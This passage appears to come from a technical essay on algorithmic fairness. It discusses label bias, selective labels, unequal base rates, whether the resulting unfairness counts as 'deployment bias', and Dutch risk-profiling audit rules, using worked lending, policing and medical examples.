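Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, studied two models that became less fair, or unfair in a different way, in a new setting. For each model, they drew a diagram of how they thought the variables affected one another. They then tested whether each variable differed between the old and new settings after adjusting for its causes in the diagram.

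The first model identified skin conditions from photographs and patient information. The researchers trained it on 12,024 American cases and applied it to 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 1 percentage point on American cases and almost 13 points on Colombian cases.

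The Colombian patients were older than the American patients, and some conditions were more or less common among them even at the same age and sex, so base rates had changed. But the images also differed between the two countries, even for patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. Among older women with one condition, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. The shift therefore violated the assumption that guarantees stable error rates.

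The second model used the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether they would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The researchers trained it on general intensive care units and tested it on cardiac units in the same hospital system. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups the model served worse in the general units and better in the cardiac units. The two sets of patients differed in age, other illnesses and treatments.

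Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the second model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The adjustment reduced the gap between age groups almost to zero in those units but increased it from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units.

### Later evidence from hospitals

Chest X-ray models can have different fairness gaps at different hospitals. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 models at two American hospitals, using the same threshold for all patients. At one hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models, and the typical gap was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the condition. At the other, it differed significantly in 54 models, and the typical gap was 6. The groups compared may explain part of this difference,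 since only the first hospital's data included Hispanic patients, who usually had the lowest false positive rate there.

The models separated sick patients from healthy ones about equally well in every racial group, with no significant differences at either hospital. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases. Unequal prevalence could produce this pattern by giving one group higher scores overall, but Lotfinia and colleagues didn't isolate its effect, and the patients may have differed in other ways.

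Groups' error rates can also diverge over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used surgeries performed at American veterans' hospitals in 2013 to train three models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tracked the models' performance until 2023. The data covered 1.74 million operations in all.

At the start, each model's FPR was 9 to 13 percentage points lower for women than for men. This gap widened in all three models over the following decade, although the overall rates of death and pneumonia changed little. The pneumonia model's gap between black and white patients also grew. Group-conditional prior shift can't explain these changes, because it would have left each group's FPR at its 2013 level. The recorded features of patients who had no complications must have changed as well.

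Davis and colleagues also tested a common form of maintenance, in which developers recalibrate a model when its predictions for the whole population become less accurate. Recalibrating brought the gap between men and women in the readmission model back to about its original size and slowed its growth in the mortality model. It had no effect on the gap in the pneumonia model, even after four updates.

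## Where unequal base rates come from, and whether this is deployment bias

Organisations usually take base rates from their own records, which can be incomplete or out of date. When the records show different base rates for two groups, the imbalance has at least four possible sources:

- A real difference: young workers repay less often than experienced ones, perhaps because they earn less.
- Unequal measurement: the outcome is equally common in both groups, but someone detects or records it more often in one of them.
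- Selective labels: the organisation knows the outcome only for people it selected or investigated.
- Sampling or change over time: the records describe different people from those on whom the organisation now uses the model.

Recorded base rates often differ between groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists them for eight pairs of groups in datasets that fairness researchers often use. In all eight, the historically advantaged group has the higher rate of the outcome that tends to bring loans, treatment or lighter penalties. In German credit data, 73 per cent of people over 25 were good risks, compared with 58 per cent of younger people. We can't tell from these figures alone why the groups differ.

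### Unequal measurement

Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and 20 per cent of each group commit an offence. The police patrol the first group more heavily and detect 80 per cent of its offenders, but only 40 per cent of the second group's. Each group has 200 offenders, but the records contain 160 from the first and 80 from the second. The recorded base rates are therefore 16 and 8 per cent.

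Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, use the term label bias for errors in the outcome that a model learns to predict. They cite a study of Seattle, where the police concentrated on certain areas and arrested a larger share of the black people who delivered drugs than of the white people who did. Another study used mobile phone movements to estimate how often people sped, and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for speeding rates.

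Unequal detection explains differences in arrest rates better for some offences than for others. According to *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020), surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor in arrests.

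Label bias can make a fair classifier look unfair. Suppose a classifier flags 70 per cent of offenders and 30 per cent of everyone else in both groups, and the police are as likely to detect the offenders it flags as those it misses.

| | True outcomes, both groups | Records, heavily policed group | Records, lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Selection rate | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
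| True positive rate (TPR) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The classifier passes all three tests of group fairness on the true outcomes. An auditor who used the records would find slightly unequal false positive rates, and would think a flag was twice as likely to be right in the heavily policed group. The auditor could be sure only of the selection rates, because they don't depend on outcomes.

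Label bias can also make an unfair model look fair. If two people each have a 50 per cent chance of offending, the one in the heavily policed group has a 40 per cent chance of a recorded offence and the one in the lightly policed group has a 20 per cent chance. A model that predicts the records accurately, and can tell which group a person belongs to, will give them those scores. With a threshold of 30 per cent, it flags only the person from the heavily policed group. An auditor who compared the scores with the records would find the model calibrated within both groups.

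The same problem affects features. If detection rates were the same in the past as they are now, four recorded offences correspond to about five real ones in the heavily policed group and ten in the lightly policed one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated a model that predicts arrests from past arrests. Adding neighbourhood information always improved its predictions of arrests. But when the neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour, adding it made the model worse at predicting offending, because it raised the scores of people whose arrest records already overstated how often they offended.

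### COMPAS and reoffending that the police miss

After the COMPAS dispute, some people concluded that the racial gaps in error rates resulted only from unequal rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues therefore asked whether the gaps would disappear if white defendants actually reoffended as often as black defendants but more of them escaped arrest. For simplicity, they assumed that the records were complete for black defendants and that there were no false arrests. For the true reoffending rates to be equal under these assumptions, about 12 per cent of white defendants must have reoffended without being caught.

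At least one of the gaps would stay the same or grow, because they would narrow only under incompatible conditions. The recorded false positive rate for white defendants is 23 per cent, so it would rise towards the black defendants' 45 per cent only if COMPAS had labelled fewer than 23 per cent of the hidden reoffenders high risk. The recorded false negative rate for white defendants is 48 per cent, so it would fall towards the black defendants' 28 per cent only if COMPAS had labelled more than 52 per cent of the hidden reoffenders high risk.

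For example, in ProPublica's data, about 294 of the 2,454 white defendants would be hidden reoffenders. If COMPAS had labelled the same share of them high risk as it did of the known white reoffenders, the false negative rate for white defendants would not change, but their false positive rate would fall from 23 to 16 per cent.

Findings about calibration are even more fragile. COMPAS passed a statistical test of calibration by race, but Fogliato and colleagues calculated that it would fail if there were just 20 hidden reoffenders among the white defendants with a score of 8. They also built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but this apparent bias could vanish if about 7 per cent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Both figures are minimums because they assume that the hidden reoffenders have the scores at which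 they affect the test most.

### Whether fairness constraints can undo label bias

Ceccon and colleagues tested how label bias in training data affects models. They changed 20 per cent of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, trained models on the altered data, and tested them on unaltered data. The gap in true positive rates between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21 for a model that predicted income and from 0.01 to 0.09 for one that read chest X-rays. For a model that predicted employment, the gap between ethnic groups stayed at 0.05.

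The difference depended largely on proxies. The income data and the X-rays reliably revealed a person's sex, so the models could learn a separate, wrong pattern for women. The employment data revealed much less about ethnicity. A model that can't tell the groups apart has to learn one rule for everyone, and the correct labels in the other group keep that rule roughly accurate. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a similar result for medical images after researchers mislabelled 25 per cent of one group's positive cases. Keeping group membership from a model can therefore protect a group whose records are biased, although it harmed the city students in the admissions example, whose records were accurate but meant something different from other students' records.

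A developer who tries to close the gap using biased records may make it worse. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". The researchers corrupted the labels for models that outline objects in images, to compare the measured gap between groups with the true one. On celebrity photographs, increasing the corruption from 50 to 75 per cent reduced the measured gap from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0.

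Some fairness constraints can nevertheless correct for label bias. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, imagine an employer whose records wrongly mark some qualified candidates from a disadvantaged group as unqualified. With enough of these errors, even the group's strongest candidates will mostly have negative labels, and the model that best fits the records will reject the whole group. If the employer requires equal TPRs, a model that rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group must also reject everyone in the majority, which makes it much less accurate.

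Under certain conditions, the model that best fits the biased records while having equal true positive rates across groups is also the most accurate model for predicting the true outcomes. For example, this holds at any level of mislabelling below 100 per cent if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and the best possible classifier is wrong less than a third of the time.

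The policing table suggests why the choice of constraint matters. When the police miss offenders at random, the recorded TPRs remain equal but the recorded FPRs become unequal. A developer who required equalized odds on those records would rule out a classifier that is fair on the true outcomes.

Blum and Stangl write that statistical parity fails as well, but their counterexample removes half of the disadvantaged group's positive cases from the data. Mislabelling alone doesn't affect selection rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) derives exact conditions for both constraints. Its formulas imply that, with mislabelling alone, statistical parity works whenever equal TPRs do.

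These results depend on the strong assumptions that the groups have equal true base rates and that the mislabelling is unrelated to people's features. An employer who knew that the true base rates were equal would already know that the recorded imbalance was false. Detection often depends on features, for instance if the police notice drug deals in the street more often than indoors. Sharma and Deshpande add that recovery eventually fails if each round of data collection repeats the mislabelling and drops some of the group's negative cases. They consider such models of bias too simple to represent real data.

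### Selective labels

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses loans as its main example of this problem, in which a decision determines whose outcomes become known.

Selective labels can hide a real imbalance. Suppose the bank lends to exactly the applicants the calibrated model approves. Its records will contain 3,400 experienced borrowers and 200 young ones, and 55 per cent of each group will have repaid. The recorded base rates are equal, although the rates among all applicants are one third and one tenth. Selective labels can also create a false imbalance. If young and experienced applicants are equally reliable but the bank sets a stricter standard for the young, the young borrowers in its records will look more reliable.

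A fairness test on records of accepted applicants only can be meaningless. The true positive rate (TPR) is 100 per cent in both groups, however many good applicants the bank turned away. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that for two other measures, too, finding no gap among accepted applicants doesn't rule out a gap among all applicants. Statistical parity doesn't have this problem.

The bank could estimate the missing outcomes with another model, but the estimates can introduce new distortion. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated base rate equals its rejection rate times the average error among rejected applicants. The calibrated model rejects 43 per cent of experienced applicants and 90 per cent of young ones, and 5 per cent of those rejected would have repaid. If the bank assumes 10 per cent would have, it overstates the experienced workers' base rate by about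 2 percentage points and the young workers' by 4.5. The estimated gap between the groups is then 21 points instead of 23.3.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) confirms that, without further assumptions, nobody can determine the disparities that depend on true outcomes. The bank could address this more directly by approving some applicants whom the model would reject and seeing whether they repay, but it would lose money on most of them.

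Selective labels can become unequal measurement when an organisation records unknown outcomes as negative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) represents missing outcomes as zeros. A benefits agency does the same if it counts everyone it hasn't investigated as honest. Suppose 20 per cent of each group commit fraud, and the agency investigates a random 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. If every investigation is accurate, the agency's records will show fraud rates of 16 and 8 per cent, the same false imbalance as in the policing example.

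Label errors don't always increase unfairness. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) found that when inaccurate labels made two groups' recorded fraud rates equal, models tended to have equal error rates for both groups. But an investigator who saw only those records couldn't tell that the true rates differed.

### Samples that don't match the population

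Even correct records can give the wrong base rate if they come from an unrepresentative sample. If young applicants who repaid are half as likely as others to appear in the bank's sample, the sample will contain 100 of them and 1,800 young applicants who didn't repay. The base rate for young applicants will then appear to be about 5 per cent instead of 10.

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give the example of an infectious disease for which hospitals have data only on people who were ill enough to be screened. They also note that data representing Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston 30 years later. In the last case, the sample may have been accurate when it was collected, and the population has changed since.

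### The argument that the unfairness is deployment bias

Bargh and colleagues consider only imbalances in correctly recorded outcomes. Their argument that the resulting unfairness is deployment bias can be set out in four steps:

1. The model is independent of the sensitive attribute, so it has the same trade-off between true and false positives in both groups.
2. When an organisation applies the model to groups with unequal base rates, the model can't satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds unless its decisions are random.
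3. Since the model works in the same way for both groups, the unfairness comes purely from the imbalance among the people to whom the organisation applies it.
4. Unfairness that comes from the people to whom an organisation applies a model, rather than from the model itself, is deployment bias.

They don't state the fourth step, but the conclusion requires it.

The second step follows from the incompatibility theorem. The third is true of the equal-error model, but the gap formula shows that unequal base rates lead to unequal selection rates only because the bank has chosen a model that can predict repayment.

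The fourth step is the weakest. Any set of people has base rates, including the people in a test dataset. In Bargh and colleagues' mortgage example, the test data already contain the imbalance. The bank can therefore see the gap in approval rates before it assesses any new applicants, so deployment does not cause the gap.

### Suresh and Guttag's definition

Suresh and Guttag define deployment bias more narrowly, as a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people actually use it. It is one of seven sources of harm in their framework, five of which matter here:

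| Source of harm | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe leads the model to harmful results | Young workers really do repay less often |
| Representation bias | The development data under-represent some of the people on whom the organisation uses the model | The sample leaves out many young workers who repaid |
| Measurement bias | A recorded feature or outcome is a poor substitute for the real one, or its accuracy differs between groups | The police detect 80 per cent of offenders in one group and 40 per cent in the other |
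| Evaluation bias | The test data don't represent the people on whom the organisation uses the model | The bank tests the model on groups with equal base rates, but its applicants have unequal ones |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for a different purpose, or in a different way, from the one intended | Judges use a prediction of reoffending to decide the length of a sentence |

The two remaining sources concern how developers fit the model. One of them, aggregation bias, covers the admissions rule that misread city students' records.

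Suresh and Guttag distinguish the function that turns a person's features into a prediction from the function that turns that prediction and other information into a decision. Deployment bias arises in the second function, which often involves human judgement. For example, it may be deployment bias if a loan officer sees the equal-error model's yes for a young applicant and rejects the applicant anyway, but the lower repayment rate among young applicants is not deployment bias.

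They acknowledge that their categories overlap and that "bias" has many meanings, and other researchers, including Bargh and colleagues, are free to use "deployment bias" more broadly. But a broad definition is useful only if it separates problems that arise when an organisation uses a model from problems that existed before then.

### Three cases

The two usages can be compared on three cases. The first two apply the equal-error model to mortgage applicants, and the third uses the classifier from the policing example.

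| Where the base rates are unequal | Selection rates in testing | Selection rates in use | Bargh and colleagues' usage | Suresh and Guttag's usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test data and in use | 43% and 34% | 43% and 34% | Deployment bias | Historical bias |
| Only in use | 42% and 42% | 43% and 34% | Deployment bias | Evaluation bias |
| Only in the records | 38% and 38% | 38% and 38% | Outside their argument, which assumes correct records | Measurement bias |

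The label "deployment bias" is misleading when the same imbalance exists in the test data and in use. The bank's applicants are just like the people in its test data, and the bank uses the model for its intended purpose. If the gap is harmful, it comes from the difference between young and experienced workers' circumstances, so "historical bias" is a better label.

The label "deployment bias" fits best when the imbalance exists only in use, so that the model passed statistical parity in testing but fails it among the bank's own applicants. Suresh and Guttag's term "evaluation bias" fits if the bank chose unrepresentative test data. It fits less well if the data were representative at the time and a recession later reduced young workers' ability to repay, because the test was sound and the problem is that the bank kept relying on it. Their definition of deployment bias could also apply if,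 for example, the bank bought a model built to assess experienced workers and used it on first-time buyers.

When the imbalance exists only in the records, the label is wrong. The policing classifier selects equal shares of both groups and has equal error rates on the true outcomes, so it is not unfair in the way Bargh and colleagues describe. A different model trained on those records might well flag more people in the heavily policed group, but it would have learned to do so before deployment.

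The name given to a bias matters because it suggests who should act, and when. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues whose models work badly for women. A medical researcher's model misses heart attacks in women because the training data include too few women, and adding more women's records improves it. A co-worker's hiring model underrates women because it learned from human ratings of candidates, and adding more women with the same kind of ratings does not improve it.

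If an imbalance is real and already visible in the test data, the developer can find the resulting gap before release and decide with the bank which fairness test matters most. Calling the gap deployment bias could let the developer pass responsibility for it to the bank, even though it was visible in the developer's own results. Suresh and Guttag suggest that developers can sometimes counter historical bias by over-sampling or under-sampling parts of the training data, but that wouldn't change who applies for mortgages. A retrained model that predicted repayment with equal error rates would still approve a larger share of experienced workers.

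If the imbalance appears only when the model is in use, the organisation using it is best placed to act. A company that sells one model to 50 banks can't know the base rates among each bank's applicants, but each bank can compare its own applicants with the test data and repeat the tests. If the imbalance exists only in the records, whoever decides how to measure the outcome needs to fix it. More arrest data from the same police force would repeat the error, but a survey of offending or a random sample of investigations could reveal it.

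### The comparison with the base-rate fallacy

Bargh and colleagues also call the conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds "a sort of base-rate fallacy". In psychology, the base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging how likely something is from evidence about one case while ignoring how common it is in general. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it well known in the 1970s.

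A loan officer could easily make this mistake with the equal-error model. The officer knows that the model gives a yes to 70 per cent of people who will repay and 30 per cent of people who won't. When a young applicant gets a yes, the officer concludes that the applicant has a 70 per cent chance of repaying. The real chance is 21 per cent. Of every 100 young applicants, 10 repay and 7 of those get a yes, but so do 27 of the 90 who don't repay.

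A fallacy in this sense is a mistake in someone's reasoning, which the officer can correct by taking the base rate into account. The conflict between the two fairness tests isn't a fallacy of this kind, because the gap in selection rates remains even if everyone at the bank reasons perfectly. One of the remedies Bargh and colleagues propose for their "fallacy" is to remove the causes of unequal base rates from society, which would change the base rates rather than correct anyone's reasoning.

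The comparison works better for people who interpret fairness tests. An auditor ignores the base rates if they see approval rates of 43 and 34 per cent and conclude that the model must reject more of the young workers who would repay. A developer also ignores them by promising equal approval rates because the error rates are equal. Checking for unequal base rates, as Bargh and colleagues advise, would help to prevent both mistakes.

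## What an audit of training and test data misses

Before a bank starts using a model, an auditor has the model and past cases with known outcomes. Bargh and colleagues argue that an assessment based only on this material is incomplete, because base rates may be unequal among later applicants. How much the auditor misses depends on which checks they run and how closely the past cases resemble the later applicants' cases.

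### Four checks before release

The quickest check is to read the model's list of inputs. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, reports broad agreement in the Netherlands that leaving out a protected characteristic is enough to prevent direct discrimination. Some legal scholars, however, argue that using certain proxies also counts as direct discrimination.

An auditor can also search the list of inputs for proxies. *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), an assessment framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, includes postcode, income, family size and a recently issued citizen number among the proxies for race and nationality. Other proxies are less obvious. Investigators found a criterion in some of the Dutch tax authority's lists that combined high medical costs with surnames ending in "ic". Applying it would mean more checks on people with eastern European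 backgrounds. But a list of inputs doesn't show how many people in each group will get a yes.

An auditor can also change an applicant's recorded group, leave everything else the same, and see whether the model's decision changes. A blind model always passes this test because it ignores group membership. If the auditor relabelled all 2,000 young applicants as experienced, the equal-error model would still approve the same 680, and the auditor would learn nothing about the gap in approval rates.

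A more demanding version of the test estimates what an applicant's whole file would have looked like if they had belonged to the other group. For example, if a young worker were older, their income might also be higher. The estimate depends on assumptions about what causes what, which are hard to defend. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in Dutch public and semi-public organisations and found that they hardly used such tests.

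The other two checks use test data that the developer kept out of training. The auditor can compare the groups' error rates, which requires known outcomes, or their selection rates, which doesn't. The table applies all four checks to the equal-error model, with two sets of test data, and to the college admissions rule that misclassified city students. The table assumes that the college's later applicants resemble its earlier ones.

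| | Equal-error model, unequal base rates in test data | Equal-error model, equal base rates in test data | Admissions rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the group an input? | No | No | No |
| Answers that change when the group changes | None | None | None |
| True positive rates (TPR) | 70% and 70% | 70% and 70% | 80% and 10% |
| False positive rates (FPR) | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 20% and 5% |
| Selection rates in testing | 43% and 34% | 42% and 42% | 50% and 7.5% |
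| Selection rates in use | 43% and 34% | 43% and 34% | 50% and 7.5% |

### Three ways to miss the gap

An auditor may never calculate the relevant measure. When the test data have unequal base rates, they already contain the gap between 43 and 34 per cent, but an auditor who compares only error rates will miss it. Calculating one more measure on the same data would reveal it. Bargh and colleagues' own mortgage example is such a case, so it shows that auditors need more than one measure, but not that they need data from the model's use. All 14 of Weerts's interviewees said they looked at over- and under-representation, and at error rates where they could.

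The base rates in the test data may also differ from those in the population where the classifier is used. If both groups in the test data repay equally often, the classifier passes all four checks, and no further calculation on those data alone will reveal the gap that appears in use. The auditor needs information about the people who will apply.

Finally, outcomes may be unknown once the model is in use, because borrowers take years to repay or because an agency inspects only some people. Weerts notes that nobody can then reliably estimate the true and false positive rates without further assumptions.

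Inspecting a random sample would solve this problem, but the interviewees gave several reasons why organisations avoid it. Lending to people who almost certainly can't repay would harm them. Inspectors see little point in checking people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong. Violations can also be so rare that a random sample contains hardly any. If 1 per cent of people break a rule, 1,000 random inspections will find about ten violators. A TPR of 70 per cent estimated from ten people has a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points either way.

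### Forecasting the gap before release

An auditor who knows a model's error rates may not have to wait for real applicants. Under group-conditional prior shift those rates carry over, so the auditor can put the base rate they expect into the selection-rate formula:

q = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

The bank can forecast the equal-error model's selection rates from the base rates it expects. Base rates of one third and one tenth give selection rates of 43.3 and 34 per cent, even if the test data had equal base rates. Asiaee and Aryan recommend using their formulas in this way to forecast violations of statistical parity.

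An auditor who is unsure what base rates to expect can report the results for a range of them. For the equal-error model, every 10-point difference between the groups' base rates adds 4 points to the gap in selection rates. A bank that would tolerate a gap of 5 points could therefore use the model wherever the base rates differ by no more than 12.5 points.

The forecast fails if the error rates change. When half of each group has a steady income, the calibrated model has a TPR of 0.917 and an FPR of 0.321. Putting the expected base rates into the formula gives selection rates of 52 per cent for experienced workers and 38 per cent for young ones. But if the base rates change because young workers lose their steady incomes and experienced workers gain them, the actual selection rates are 57 per cent for experienced workers and 10 per cent for young ones. The gap would then be 47 points instead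 of the 14 the auditor forecast.

A different assumption gives the right answer in that case. If the shares of approved and rejected applicants who repay stay at 0.55 and 0.05, the selection rate is

q = (p − 0.05) / (0.55 − 0.05)

which gives 57 and 10 per cent. For the equal-error model, the same method would predict that the bank approves minus 16 per cent of young workers. That result is impossible, so the auditor would at least know that the assumption was wrong.

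Bargh and colleagues' claim therefore holds for audits that use only the rates in the test data. An auditor who also forecasts future base rates can find the gap in advance, if the forecast is good and the auditor knows why the rates will differ. A hospital may know enough if it expects a disease to become more common without a change in symptoms, but a bank facing a recession probably doesn't, because a recession changes people's finances as well as their chance of repaying.

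### The Dutch framework for risk profiling

In January 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published its framework on discrimination by race and nationality in risk profiling, replacing one from 2021. Risk profiling means selecting people for checks by general criteria that supposedly go with breaking a rule, without concrete grounds to suspect them. Being selected is therefore a disadvantage. The framework applies to companies as well as public bodies.

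An organisation first has to determine whether its profile uses race or nationality directly. Direct use of race is always forbidden, even if statistics show that one ethnic group breaks a rule more often. If the criteria look neutral, the organisation has to determine whether they affect one group disproportionately. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens defines a disproportionate effect as a higher chance of being checked than the average under random selection.

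A disproportionate effect is not yet discrimination. The organisation can still justify it by showing that

- the profile has a legitimate aim
- it finds more violations than random checks would
- no reasonable alternative would do less harm
- the benefits are in proportion to the harm.

A small gain in effectiveness is not enough, and the Institute expects profiles with a substantially unequal effect on ethnic groups to pass very rarely.

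Bargh and colleagues apply their warning about assessments that cover only training and testing to this framework. They also criticize it for recommending statistical parity without explicitly mentioning measures based on false positives and false negatives.

The Institute asks for more than an audit of training and test data. Organisations have to try out a profile before use, without imposing penalties, and then monitor whether it continues to work. While the profile is active, they must periodically review any signs of discrimination and allow for statistical checks on unequal effects. The Institute reasons that a person selected for a check sees only their own case, whereas the organisation has the information that would reveal a pattern.

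The objection about error rates is stronger. The framework does use outcomes to test whether a profile finds more violations than random checks, but only for the profile as a whole. A profile could find twice as many violations as random checks and still select innocent people in one group twice as often as innocent people in another.

Weerts, whose report the Institute commissioned, does cover error rates. In one invented example, an organisation checks 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. It suspects that men break the rule more often, so it compares people with the same outcome:

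| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for a check | 40% | 20% |
| Selected, among those who broke the rule | 60% | 50% |
| Selected, among those who did not | 10% | 10% |

These figures imply that 60 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women broke the rule. If the profile had selected female violators as often as male ones, it would have selected 22.5 per cent of all women. Unequal base rates therefore account for 17.5 points of the 20-point gap, and the lower TPR for women accounts for the other 2.5. An auditor with only the first row of the table could not have calculated this split.

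### Demographic population representativity

The Dutch version of statistical parity, which Bargh and colleagues call demographic population representativity, compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population.

The two versions are equivalent. If N₁ is the number of young workers, N the number of people in the whole population, and q₁ and q their respective selection rates, then young workers' share of the people selected is (q₁ × N₁) / (q × N). This equals their share of the population, N₁ / N, only if q₁ = q. Experienced workers must then also have selection rate q, which is statistical parity. The Institute's comparison with random checks amounts to the same thing, because under random selection everyone's chance of a check is q.

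The two versions can still make the same gap look larger or smaller. Young workers receive 20.7 per cent of the equal-error model's approvals and make up 25 per cent of applicants, a ratio of 0.83. Their selection rate divided by the experienced workers' rate is 0.78. An auditor who applied the American 80 per cent rule to the shares would therefore pass the model, although it fails the rule on selection rates. Weerts points out that the rule has no standing in Dutch law.

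The equivalence also holds only if both shares come from the same population. Suppose people with a migration background run 40 per cent of the businesses in a sector but make up 20 per cent of the national population. About 40 per cent of the businesses checked at random in that sector would be theirs, which looks like double their fair share to an auditor who compares it with the national figure. The Institute therefore tells organisations to compare against the people who could have been selected for the check.

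A different reference population can be useful when the auditor doesn't know who was rejected. Weerts describes a journalist who wants to know whether university courses with limited places are fair to applicants of different genders. The journalist can find out who started each course but not who applied, so must compare those students with school pupils who took the relevant subjects. A difference in gender makeup between the two groups could then come from the selection or from who chose to apply.

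Even with the right population, the error rates can't be determined from the result. A model can pass with unequal error rates, as at Point D in the mortgage example, or fail with equal ones, as the equal-error model does. Bargh and colleagues therefore advise researchers without outcome data to estimate the base rates, or look for evidence that they are unequal, before interpreting the result.

### The student-grant inspections

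DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, checks whether students who receive a grant for living away from home are entitled to it. An audit that DUO commissioned in 2024 used data from the national statistics office on students' migration backgrounds. According to Weerts, officials had manually selected students with a non-European migration background for a home visit six times as often as students of Dutch or other European origin.

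Bargh and colleagues cite this audit as an example of using demographic population representativity when outcomes are known only for the people inspected. In principle, part of the difference could arise because misuse of the grant was more common in one group. But if officials had made errors at the same rates in both groups, the ratio between the selection rates could not have exceeded the ratio between the base rates, so students with a non-European background would have had to misuse the grant at least six times as often as the others. A large enough failure of statistical parity can therefore be informative even without data on outcomes.

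The case also shows why auditing a model's output may not be enough. Officials introduced the sixfold difference during manual selection, so testing the algorithm alone would not have found it. According to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, people inside DUO noticed early on that the checks might be discriminatory, but DUO did not act.

### Monitoring duties and access to sensitive data

In its January 2025 framework, the Institute expected most risk profiles to count as high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. According to the framework, the Act requires regular checks of such systems and an assessment of their effects on fundamental rights, and forbids the use of a system that no longer meets the requirements. The regular checks will reveal a base-rate problem only if they include selection rates for each group.

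To calculate those rates, an organisation has to know which group people belong to. Sex and age are often on file, but European data protection law treats migration background and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations may not process without a specific exception. Weerts set out the main options as they stood in January 2026:

- The people concerned can give explicit consent.
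- A national law can allow the processing for a substantial public interest, but the Netherlands had no general law of this kind for discrimination testing.
- Public bodies can work with Statistics Netherlands, which has legal permission to use such data for research under certain conditions.
- Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows the use of sensitive data to test for discrimination, under strict conditions and only for high-risk systems.

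Weerts expected the courts would have to decide which systems the last exception covers. Some interviewees said it can take years to learn whether they may use data their organisation already holds. Others had tried using postcode as a substitute for migration background when comparing selection rates. Researchers at the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis have developed a tool that lets a third party run the test, so the organisation never sees the sensitive data. Statistics Netherlands can't help with religion or sexual orientation, because its data don't include them.

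### Estimating base rates without outcomes

If an organisation can calculate selection rates by group, it may be able to work out the base rates too. Rearranging the selection-rate formula gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the bank knows from testing that the equal-error model has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 among young workers, and it is now approving 34 per cent of them. The estimated base rate is

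p = (0.34 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.10

For experienced workers, a selection rate of 43.3 per cent gives a base rate of one third. The bank can then estimate the positive predictive value (PPV) for young workers as 0.10 × 0.7 / 0.34 = 0.21, years before any of them has finished repaying.

This method assumes that each group's error rates in use are the same as in testing, as they are under group-conditional prior shift. It also requires accurate estimates of those error rates, a model that can distinguish repayers from non-repayers, and enough new applicants whose group the bank knows. The formula divides by 0.4, so a 1-point error in the selection rate becomes a 2.5-point error in the estimated base rate. With 2,000 young applicants, sampling error in the selection rate alone gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 15 per cent for the base rate. If the true FPR were 0.32 instead of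 0.30, the estimate would fall from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

The formula's estimates sometimes reveal that error rates have changed since testing, but not always. In testing, the calibrated model had a TPR of 0.917 and an FPR of 0.321. In use, it approves 10 per cent of young workers, which gives an impossible estimated base rate of minus 37 per cent. The estimate for experienced workers is 41 per cent, which looks reasonable, but the true figure is 33 per cent. Any selection rate between the old FPR and the old TPR gives a possible base rate, so the bank can't confirm from selection rates alone that its error rates have stayed the same. In the American veterans' hospitals, the gap between men's and women's false positive rates changed over a decade of use.

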